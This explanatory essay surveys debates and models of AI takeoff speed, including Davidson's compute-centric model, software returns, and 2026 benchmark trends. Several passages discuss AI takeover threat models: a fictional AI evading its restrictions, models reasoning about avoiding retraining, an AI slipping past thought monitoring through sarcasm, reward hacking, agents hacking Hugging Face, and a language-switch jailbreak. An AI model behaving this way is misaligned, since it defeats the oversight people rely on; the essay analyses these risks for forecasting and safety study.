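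The example also counts only raw operations, not improvements in algorithms. Forecasters often use "effective compute" instead, which adjusts training computation for those improvements. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year while raw computation grew fivefold, effective compute would grow 15-fold. The gap would then fall from nine months to a bit over five, and the wait from ten years to six.

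In the 2026 interview, Greenblatt expected AI systems to produce much of the acceleration. His median guess was that once AI matched the best human experts at AI research, the field would make four or five years of progress in one year. If scaling alone would cross the gap in a year, progress at that rate would cross it in about three months or less. This scenario is closer to Arnold's third world, where self-improvement bends the curve, than to pure scaling. Patel had long been sceptical because he expected limits on computation and on data from human experts to slow progress, but he came away thinking Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that the speedup was plausible.

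Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research fully in about 2030 or 2031, and put his median for AI that beats all humans on the job at around 2033. He said that if he saw AI research fully automated, he would probably expect the second milestone within a year, which is shorter than the two or three years between these dates.

These statements are consistent. Suppose there are five equally likely futures, with automation in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2034 or 2040. The second milestone comes one year after automation in every future except the 2029 one, where it comes four years after. The medians are then 2031 and 2033, two years apart, although the gap is one year in four of the five futures. Subtracting one published median from another is therefore a poor way to estimate how long somebody expects takeoff to last.

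### Other ways to describe a takeoff

The commenter who wanted to replace the adjectives with a start, an end and a number had in mind the gap between "wakeup" and the point when a group of AIs could take over the world if they coordinated. Wakeup is when AI is capable enough that senior government officials realise AGI and superintelligence are coming. Almost by definition, the gap is when governments could take unprecedented action that still mattered.

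That makes it a useful gap for planning, but the commenter acknowledged that its length depends not only on AI but also on who is in government and how well institutions could fight a rogue AI. If officials take notice a year late, the gap is a year shorter, even with the same capability curve.

Another commenter suggested giving three numbers: the years until transformative AI, then the years until fully human-level AI, and then the years until superintelligence. In mid-2024 this commenter's own numbers were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, while a researcher friend's were more like 4, 2 and 0.1. The friend therefore expected a longer takeoff if it is counted from transformative AI (2.1 years instead of 1.5), but a shorter one if it is counted from fully human-level AI (about five weeks instead of six months). Other people the commenter had talked to seemed to expect something like 20, 80 and never.

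Another commenter found "smooth" and "sharp" too abstract, and preferred to ask whether takeoff would happen inside a single AI, project, company or country, or across many of them. They thought that people who explain why a fast takeoff matters often end up talking about concentrated power anyway, and that it would be more productive to discuss how one laboratory could outcompete everyone else. They considered concentrated power dangerous whether an AI is misaligned or people are misusing it.

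This revives the question Hanson thought most important in 2008. But we can't infer from it how long anyone would have to respond. Ten companies could all go from transformative AI to superintelligence in the same month, and one government could take 20 years to do it alone.

A commenter proposed a further distinction between "external" takeoffs, in which AI improves as part of the wider economy and research community, and "internal" ones, in which one AI system or a group of them improves itself by a process outsiders can't follow. The commenter noted that even an internal takeoff could be incremental from the AI's point of view, but people might have very little influence over it because almost nothing outside the AI would be relevant to the process. (The terms "economic" and "atomic" takeoff also came up in the thread, depending on whether AI transforms the economy before it can transform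 the physical world on its own.) Arnold found these terms interesting but thought they assumed too much about the mechanism, which he didn't consider decisive for strategy.

Others cared about how fast AI improved relative to people. If people can learn from AI systems and work effectively with them, human abilities may rise along with AI's, and a takeoff that would seem impossibly fast today might be manageable when it happens. The commenter who raised this thought Christiano might expect it, but doubted that people would keep up, because an AGI's thoughts would be highly alien and aligning it would be extremely hard. If the commenter is right, calendar time is a better guide to how sudden the takeoff will seem.

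### What each definition is for

A shape definition helps developers predict the next system from earlier ones. If capability has followed a steady trend and nothing is about to change it, they can estimate what their next model will be able to do and prepare suitable tests. They also have reason to hope that methods for controlling the current model will mostly work on the next one.

Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee either benefit. Greenblatt distinguished it from two related properties, one of which is predictability. If progress came from hundreds of small innovations, with 50 in one year and 300 the next, the curve would have no jumps, but a forecast based on the first year would be far too low.

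The other is whether developers can train models at any level of capability they choose, which he called tunability. If they can, researchers could study models with capabilities between those of two released models, even if released models improved in leaps. Greenblatt considered this a very weak assumption, though he said some people doubted it. Somebody would still need to build the intermediate models and spend time studying them before moving on to more capable ones.

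A gap definition helps people estimate how much time they have for that and everything else, including the government action Bostrom had in mind. The gap also determines how long safety researchers can work with very powerful systems before superintelligence arrives. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers could then experiment on very powerful AI instead of guessing about it. The essay adds that this advantage has to outweigh the downside of reaching powerful AI sooner.

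For example, suppose people can choose between waiting five years for a three-year takeoff and waiting ten years for a one-year takeoff. If a year of safety work during takeoff is worth $k$ years of work beforehand, the first option is better when

$$5 + 3k > 10 + k$$

so $k$ has to be more than 2.5. Nobody knows what $k$ is, but this is a question about gaps and timelines that no amount of information about the smoothness of the curve could settle.

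The two definitions are most useful together. In Greenblatt's example with fivefold annual growth, a company that releases a model every three months uses about 50 percent more computation each time, and people see only two models between transformative AI and superintelligence. With twofold growth, each model uses about 19 percent more computation, and people see six. Slower growth gives people both smaller steps and more time to learn from them.

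### Do lessons from weaker AI carry over?

All of this assumes that what people learn from weaker systems still applies, at least in part, to stronger ones. An exchange in September 2025 concerned that assumption. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, partly because humanity would get only one chance to align it. Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that people will get more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She thought the book needed a radical discontinuity to explain why lessons from existing AI wouldn't help.

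As evidence of continuity, Collier noted that AI had spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, although Yudkowsky had predicted that it would pass from one to the other almost instantly. This counts against the prediction, but those years came mostly before the gap Greenblatt wanted to measure, so we can't infer from them how long AI will take to get from transforming research to being far above humans.

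Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), replied that continuous progress isn't necessarily slow. Harms, who also works at MIRI, pointed to AI 2027, a scenario in which forecasters extended recent trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion. He also argued that the number of chances doesn't depend on whether there is a discontinuity. If there is time for only one attempt to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, everything engineers have learned about spacecraft is relevant, but they still can't try again. Similarly, if a superintelligence that can take over the world has the wrong goals, people can't correct their mistake afterwards.

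Harms agreed with Collier that people could practise on weaker AI and learn from their failures, and he thought a long, slow period of doing so would help. But he thought they would be practising on a related, easier problem. An AI that cannot take over the world has little reason to think about how to do it, so the first AI that can might also be the first to put serious effort into deceiving people. Researchers could then learn little about that behaviour from its predecessors, even if those were only slightly less capable.

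Replying to Harms, Collier agreed that she had been wrong to say the book depended on the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion. She said the crux was whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance, and accused Harms of hiding an assumption in his definition. A superintelligence capable of taking over the world can obviously do so, but she doubted that every misaligned superintelligence would be capable of it. Designing a biological weapon, for example, might require long series of laboratory experiments that no amount of intelligence could replace. She argued that success also depends on how people and other AI systems respond.

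Collier therefore expected a wide range of AI systems that are better than human experts but unable to take over alone, whose failures people could survive and learn from. This is her best argument, but it depends on how long AI takes to cross that range as well as on the shape of the capability curve. People may have time to learn from several failures and change how they build the next system if the crossing takes three years, but probably not if it takes three weeks, even if AI's abilities rise smoothly. Collier's claim that "relatively fast" continuous progress would be enough is therefore true only if progress is slow enough for people to make those changes.

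Harms's definition has the opposite problem. If a "chance" means an attempt with an AI that could take over, then a fatal failure is always the last attempt, whatever the shape of the capability curve. His claim then follows from the definition, but it doesn't show how likely the attempt is to succeed, which depends on how much people have learned beforehand.

The argument then turned to Sable, the book's fictional AI, which thinks for 16 hours overnight and finds a way around its restrictions. Collier saw this as a discontinuity. One commenter disagreed, arguing that models in 2024 had already shown signs of reasoning about how to avoid retraining, and that Sable differed mainly in being smart enough to make a plan work. Another thought Collier still had a point, because Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes its overseers' tools fail and increases its abilities at the same time,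 which might not happen in a smoother story.

That second commenter also explained how oversight could fail without any jump in capability. In the example, a humourless overseer monitors an AI's thoughts. If the AI starts using sarcasm, the overseer may not notice that the same words now mean something else. The AI has changed only slightly, and may be no more capable, but the monitoring no longer works. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a smooth curve, because the curve doesn't measure how well people can supervise AI.

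Existing systems provide evidence for both sides. The book says companies trained models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but users found in 2024 that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the restriction. Collier replied that developers had technically fixed many of the best-known failures, such as the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and that others persisted because companies had bad incentives or other priorities. She thought companies could, if they tried, solve reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score without doing the task as intended.

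By the time of the 2026 interview, reward hacking had become part of a much bigger failure, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Patel and Greenblatt debated at length whether that kind of behaviour would lead superintelligences to cooperate in taking over the world. People had survived the failure and could study it, as Collier had hoped, but they still disagreed about what it implied for more capable systems.

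## 2023 to 2026: models that calculate the curve and the gap together

Greenblatt chose the computing requirements in his example by hand, and that choice determined the length of the gap. Since 2023, modelers have tried to estimate such numbers from data and simulate the whole takeoff, so that one calculation gives both the capability curve and the time between milestones.

### The loop inside a takeoff model

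Most of these models repeat three steps. AI does part of AI research, which makes the research faster. Faster research raises effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets developers train AI that does a larger share of the research.

A small version of such a model is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose effective compute would grow tenfold every two years if people did all the research. Suppose also that AI can already do 20 percent of research tasks, and that this share rises by 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, reaching 100 percent after a 10,000-fold increase. As before, if AI does a share $f$ of the work almost instantly, research goes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast.

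| Effective compute | Share AI can do | Pace of research | Time to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 1.25 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 40 percent | 1.67 | 1.0 years |
| 100 | 60 percent | 2.5 | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 | 80 percent | 5 | 0.2 years |
| 10,000 | 100 percent | No limit | |

With automation, the climb takes 3.2 years instead of the eight that people working alone would have needed, which is 2.5 times as fast. The pace in the last row has no limit only because the example leaves out everything else that slows research, such as model training time.

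The 3.2 years is calculated, but it depends heavily on the requirement that effective compute grow 10,000-fold. If it had to grow only a hundredfold, the climb would take 1.6 years. The curve is smooth because the calculation assumes that AI's share rises steadily with effective compute, and nothing in the loop tests that assumption.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson built the first full model of this kind for Open Philanthropy and explained its main lessons in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023). An earlier forecast, Bio Anchors, had estimated how much computation AGI would take to train and assumed that chips and algorithms would improve at steady rates until developers could afford it. In Davidson's model, those rates instead depend on research spending, which rises as AGI gets closer, and AI can automate research before it reaches AGI.

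As described earlier, his takeoff runs from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. His best guess was that the second milestone needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first.

That number is a judgment, and Davidson gave reasons why it could be much smaller or larger. If chimpanzees, with brains about a third the size of ours, couldn't do 20 percent of our tasks even with the right training, making a model three times larger might be enough to take it from 20 percent of those tasks to all of them. The larger model would take about ten times as much computation to train, because developers would also give it more data. The number could be larger if AI is much better suited to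 some tasks than others. Machines have perhaps automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to doing the rest. Davidson admitted that the chimpanzee comparison ignores this unevenness by treating intelligence as a single scale. His model does the same, which makes its takeoffs faster.

He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. His median of about three years corresponds to roughly 22-fold annual growth. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, as it did in the small example, though his model has many more parts.

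Davidson published several sets of probabilities, all of which assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Tasks in the world economy | Tasks in AI research only | World economy, if AGI is easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 percent | | |
| 1 year | 25 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| 3 years | 50 percent | 30 percent | 70 percent |
| 10 years | 80 percent | 70 percent | 90 percent |

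Takeoff lasts longer if it is measured from 20 to 100 percent of AI research tasks instead of tasks in the whole economy. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research early, so by the time it could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it would already be speeding up that research. The last column uses a median training requirement of about $10^{31}$ operations with 2020 algorithms, instead of $10^{36}$. If AGI takes that little compute to train, there is less room for a large gap between its training requirement and that of AI at the 20 percent milestone.

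All of these takeoffs end before superintelligence, which Davidson defined as AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He thought superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year, because AGI could provide a massive amount of research labour, unless people chose to go slower, as he thought they should.

Davidson's model leaves out certain kinds of discontinuous jump, so he adjusted its output by hand to allow for them. He put the probability of a takeoff of less than a year at about 15 percent if there are no jumps, and 25 percent overall. He gave a 6 percent chance to a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human range. Even if every such jump caused a takeoff of less than a year, that would raise the 15 percent only to about 20 percent. The remaining difference must come from smaller discontinuities or from imprecision in the figures,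 which Davidson described as not robust.

The model also supports Arnold's suspicion that smooth takeoffs reach superintelligence sooner, but only across futures in which AGI is equally hard to build. When Davidson held that difficulty fixed and made takeoff two years shorter, AI that could do all cognitive tasks arrived three years later, because useful AI had started helping with research later. But if AGI is easier to build than expected, it arrives sooner and takeoff is shorter too.

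A forum reader later called this "still (unfortunately)" the world's best model of takeoff. Some of its background is now dated. Davidson thought AGI was unlikely by 2030 and guessed that the AI of early 2023 couldn't readily automate even 1 percent of tasks. Modelers have since shifted their focus from the whole economy to AI research, which is likely to be automated first. Davidson did the same at Forethought, a research organisation.

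### How much software improves when research doubles

In *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separate several questions that people tend to combine, including how long AI takes to replace people as the main source of progress, how much faster progress is once it has, and whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards. Their capability curve is continuous throughout, yet they think the handover from people to AI could take anywhere from months to decades and make progress two to a hundred times faster.

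*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that whether progress keeps accelerating depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research put into it doubles. Bostrom's recalcitrance expressed a similar idea, but he did not quantify it.

The threshold is one doubling of software quality per doubling of total research. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software twice as good does twice as much research per day. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the last. If software quality has also doubled, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes the same time as before. It takes less time if software quality has more than doubled, so progress accelerates, and more time if it has less than doubled.

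If $r$ stays constant, each doubling of software takes

$$2^{(1-r)/r}$$

times as long as the last. Here is what happens over ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, if the first takes four months.

| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 171 years | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 19 months | 8.2 years |
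| 1 | Equally long | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6 weeks | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 5 days | 1.1 years |

None of these curves jumps, but the same thousandfold improvement takes from 13 months to more than three centuries. The five-day doubling is probably too fast because developers take about three months to train a leading model, though they can improve a finished one more quickly.

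Estimates of $r$ span the full range of values in this table. Past improvements in efficiency give about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for software that solves logical problems. These figures count only reductions in the computation a program needs for the same result. Better AI software also does things that earlier software couldn't, which raises $r$. Davidson and colleagues report one estimate that includes this effect, 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

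Limited compute for experiments lowers $r$. AI can write software for thousands of experiments, but running them still takes chips. Suppose research depends equally on the number of AI researchers and on the computing power for experiments. Doubling only the researchers then raises effective research by 41 percent. An $r$ of 1.6 would have the same effect as 0.8, so an acceleration turns into a slowdown. Another estimate that allows for this bottleneck gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for $r$.

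Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50 percent chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating. The chance rises to 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, and to 90 percent if AI and robots manufacture them as well. These estimates exclude regulation and other human obstacles. Improving chips is slower than improving software, though, because new chip technology takes many months to reach production and a new chip factory takes years to build. The combination most likely to accelerate could therefore still leave a fairly long gap before superintelligence.

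Any acceleration eventually ends, because $r$ drops below one as software approaches physical limits. Growth then slows, which makes the whole curve S-shaped. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree so much because the existing estimates rest on flawed data and models. This is hard to dispute, because a modeler can get almost any gap by choosing a value of $r$ within the range from 0.5 to 2.

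### The AI Futures forecasts

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its own model in December 2025. The group's forecasters rely heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

The earliest milestone in Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. TED-AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes later, followed by superintelligence.

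Between the model's publication and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had thought the time horizon was doubling every five and a half months, but new data persuaded Kokotajlo that it was doubling every four months and Lifland that it was doubling every four and a half.

Kokotajlo also shortened the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from completing three-year tasks 80 percent of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the milestone forward by about six months if each doubling takes four months. A substantial part of the change in his forecast therefore came from moving the milestone along the curve rather than from revising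 the curve.

The medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, roughly as far as those for the automated coder, so the distance between the two milestones hardly changed. That distance is only a rough guide to how long the forecasters expect the interval to be, because subtracting medians can mislead. They also found that events were happening about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario AI 2027. If that pace held throughout, a one-year gap in the scenario would last about 18 months.

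Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and look at the same evidence, yet in April their medians for the automated coder were still two years apart. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The 2027 date is earlier than Kokotajlo's April median for the automated coder alone.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

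Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought ask what happens once AI does all the research, while Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself even though people still do much of the work. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

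Their test multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than one:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the economists use 1.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. A tenfold rise in efficiency adds about 15 points.
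- **The response of research to capability** is how much more productive AI research becomes when the index rises by one point.

With these figures, one extra point on the index has to make research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The product is then

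$$1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.6$$

so the feedback isn't yet strong enough, although it seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is fragile. The economists also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. Using that estimate and changing nothing else raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the current 9 percent. But if research effort is growing tenfold a year and efficiency is only tripling, the threshold rises to 32 percent. Such rapid growth in effort isn't far-fetched, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research spending this use accounts for.

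The 9 percent figure is uncertain too. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a factor of about four in its document on Claude Mythos Preview. Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

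Limited compute for experiments is a good example. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. That suggests experiments are very important, but doesn't show how well more or better researchers could make up for running fewer experiments. Attempts to measure this from changes in prices have been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or ask managers how much doubling the number of researchers would help if compute stayed the same.

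Passing the threshold for a while wouldn't guarantee superintelligence, because AI may be able to improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on. If it makes the algorithms that use three quarters of training compute 100 times more efficient and can't improve the rest, training will need about 26 percent of the compute it did before. That is nearly a fourfold gain, and further progress on the same algorithms can't raise it above fourfold. In such a "growth spurt", as Cunningham and colleagues call it, the capability curve would steepen and then flatten, perhaps well short of superintelligence.

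AI progress might also accelerate only on tasks where results are easy to check, such as coding, parts of mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. Those may be the abilities that feed back into AI research, so the feedback loop could become very strong without AI improving as quickly at everything else. Coding ability would then take off explosively, while an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work could still be many years away.

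*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September, is the paper by 22 researchers that Exame reported on. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who can see evidence that outsiders can't. Davidson is also an author, so the paper isn't an independent check on Forethought's work.

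According to Exame, Chan and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" by its pace, as self-improvement that delivers years of progress in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the shape of the curve, as capability that reaches infinity in a finite time. If progress suddenly became 12 times as fast and stayed there, every month would bring a year of progress. That would be an explosion by Chan's definition but not by Cunningham's, because growth would not accelerate again. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 300 years would be an explosion by Cunningham's definition, even though nobody would notice anything unusual for most of that time.

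The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, because feedback that is still too weak but getting stronger is consistent with Chan and colleagues' view that the turning point is probably close.

### What the modelers assume about the curve

These models connect research, computing power and capability with continuous functions, so a smooth increase in one produces a smooth increase in the others. Because smoothness is built into them, the models can't show that progress will be free of jumps. Davidson had to allow for jumps outside the model.

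Replacing the smooth assumption with a sudden jump can make takeoff longer or shorter, depending on when takeoff is said to start. In the example at the start of this section, suppose AI's share of research stays at 20 percent until effective compute has grown a thousandfold, then jumps to 100 percent. Until the jump, research goes only 1.25 times as fast as people could manage alone, so each tenfold increase in effective compute takes 1.6 years and the whole takeoff lasts 4.8 years, compared with 3.2 in the smooth version. But if takeoff is measured from when AI can do 40 percent of research tasks, it lasts 1.8 years in the smooth version and no time in the version with the jump, because AI passes 40 and 100 percent at the same moment.

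A bend in the curve differs from a jump because the models can produce bends without anyone building them in. In the smooth version, the first tenfold increase takes 1.4 years and the last takes 0.2 years, although AI's share of the work rises evenly. Arnold could reasonably call this takeoff sharp if the change happened fast enough, but it would still be smooth under a shape definition that excludes only jumps.

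The length of the gap can change without changing the shape of the curve. If effective compute grew tenfold every ten years without AI's help, instead of every two, the smooth takeoff would last 16 years instead of 3.2, but its curve would be the same apart from being stretched fivefold in time.

Once the current pace and the distance to superintelligence are fixed, though, the curve's shape does determine the length of the gap. In the table of returns, every takeoff starts with a four-month doubling and covers the same thousandfold distance, so a higher $r$ always means a shorter takeoff. If forecasters knew the distance, they could learn a lot about the gap by studying the curve. They can measure the current pace reasonably well, but they have to guess the distance, as Davidson did with his 10,000-fold estimate.

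## 2025 and 2026: whether progress so far counts as a smooth takeoff

Even the current pace of AI progress depends on the measure used. The table compares four measures over the same six months of 2026. Earlier sections describe all of them except ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

| Measure | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
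| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | About 159 or 160, judging by the trend | 167 |
| ARC-AGI-3, best like-for-like score | 0.50 percent | 62.7 percent |
| METR's time horizon, at 50 percent success | At least 16 hours | No reliable reading |
| World output, with March as 100 | 100 | About 101.4, at its usual growth rate |

Someone who plotted only Epoch's index would find these months uneventful. Someone who plotted only ARC-AGI-3 would see an almost vertical line.

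### How the measures are built

Epoch AI, a research group, gives every model an ability score and every test a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the results. This lets people compare models that were never run on the same test. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. An Epoch update from September 2026 gives a rate of 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra equals about 16 points a year.

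AI progress sped up in 2024 without a sudden jump in capability. By September 2026 the faster pace had lasted about 2.4 years and produced as much progress as 4.6 years at the old pace, putting AI about 2.2 years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts counted an advance as a discontinuity only if it came at least ten years early, so by that rule the record is smooth. Arnold's word "sharp" might fit the speed-up, but the pace didn't quite double, which makes it a mild case of what he had in mind.

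The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at launch was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize later recorded 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7 percent for Astra on 3 September.

Some of this abruptness comes from using a percentage, which has a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a system of ability $C$ takes a test of difficulty $D$ and scores

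$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. If ability rises at a steady rate, the score follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. Epoch uses a curve of this general kind to relate scores to ability, which helps explain how its index can rise steadily while systems go from hopeless to excellent on individual tests.

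The odds, $s/(1-s)$, correct for this because they grow by the same factor every month if ability rises steadily. On ARC-AGI-3 the odds grew about 86-fold in the four months to late July, or roughly threefold a month, and 3.9-fold in the next six weeks, or about 2.7-fold a month. On this scale the vertical line becomes a very steep but fairly straight slope. Three readings can't establish a trend, though, and the earliest is so close to zero that small changes in it noticeably alter the growth factor. ARC Prize's paper originally gave 0.37 percent as the best score at launch, which would make the four-month growth 116-fold instead of 86-fold.

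The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra's 62.7 percent comes from the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare all models. On the same day, ARC Prize recorded 99.9 percent for Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A chart that mixed results from the two harnesses would show a 37-point jump on a single day.

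METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve of its success rate against task length and finding the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months after GPT-5. That implies a doubling about every three and a half months. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so beyond that level time horizons could no longer show whether progress was steady or had jumped.

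Before the time horizon reached that limit, it looked explosive on a chart marked in hours, while Epoch's index looked like a straight line. Both can show the same progress. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, while the index gains about 15 points. Each point then corresponds to tasks about 15 percent longer. The horizon would also be a straight line on a scale where every doubling takes up equal space.

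### The same models on different tasks

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of scale. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, a factor of 20 equals 15 months of progress. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's own work, the horizon seems to be a third to half as long as on METR's, which puts the same models three and a half to five and a half months behind where METR's tasks place them.

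These factors are rough and come partly from the author's own trials, in which AI systems did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects, though the code was poor. Still, the explanation is plausible. An AI working on such tasks can write its own tests and keep improving its program against them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. But in research that needs judgment, it often can't tell that it has made a mistake.

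Redwood Research also argues that doublings get easier on the checkable tasks. To see why, suppose an AI has probability $q$ of making a mistake it can't recover from in each hour of work. Its 50 percent horizon is then about $0.69/q$ hours. If $q$ falls steadily from 3 to 2 to 1 percent, the horizon grows by increasing amounts, from 23 to 35 to 69 hours, and if $q$ reaches zero there is no limit.

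The required success rate also matters. The post predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a horizon of years to decades on these tasks at 50 percent success, but only hours or days at 90 percent. The same AI would be revolutionary for a company that can throw away half the results, but might be only a moderately better tool for one that needs nearly every result to be right.

World output has barely changed in response to any of this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the doubling time of world output at about 25 years, or growth of about 2.8 percent a year. Output hasn't doubled in four years, let alone in one, so Christiano's test has no result yet. Low growth isn't good evidence that AI is having little effect on business, because a big technological advance may reduce output and employment at first, according to an argument cited by a reader of Kokotajlo's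 case against using output as a measure.

### The case that gradualists called it

People who expected a gradual takeoff can reasonably say that events so far match their prediction that useful, profitable, but less capable AI would come before anything overwhelming. Christiano wrote in 2018 that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous, but it committed Christiano to a forecast that people could check early.

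In a forum exchange in 2023, Christiano tried to calculate how much this evidence was worth. On his view, AI would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before it could double world output in a year. He represented the fast view as a guess that AI's yearly earnings before takeoff would peak somewhere between \$10 million and \$10 trillion, with every tenfold step equally likely. There are six such steps. He estimated that large general-purpose models would earn about \$1 billion in 2023, two steps up, which eliminated a third of the possibilities on the fast view. When earnings have passed $k$ of the six steps, the odds should move towards slow takeoff by a factor of

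$$\frac{1}{1 - k/6}$$

which is 1.5 at \$1 billion and 3 at \$100 billion.

Earnings have since reached about that second level. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed \$65 billion by the end of July, and The Business Times reported the same month that OpenAI's was above \$40 billion. Under Christiano's setup, someone who first gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance should now give it about 12 or 13 percent. Christiano was willing to raise the upper limit to \$100 trillion, which makes the factor 2.3 and the chance about 16 percent.

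The alignment researcher he was arguing with rejected the setup. He thought language models were not early versions of AGI at all, so a belief about how fast AGI would take off implied nothing about how much language models would earn. He compared this to the conservation of energy, which is true but doesn't predict how quickly a radioactive substance decays. He thought language models might become about as important as the internet and then level off. He also considered \$1 billion too low to surprise anyone, since translation alone was supposedly a \$60 billion industry and people had used bad machine translation since the 1990s.

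Christiano asked where the levelling off would happen, and why \$1 trillion should be possible but \$10 trillion impossible. He said that if AI transforms the world before anyone builds what his opponent called AGI, that is a slow takeoff, and AGI in that sense matters much less. So believing in a fast takeoff implies that earlier systems will have a limited effect, even if the believer hasn't put a number on the limit.

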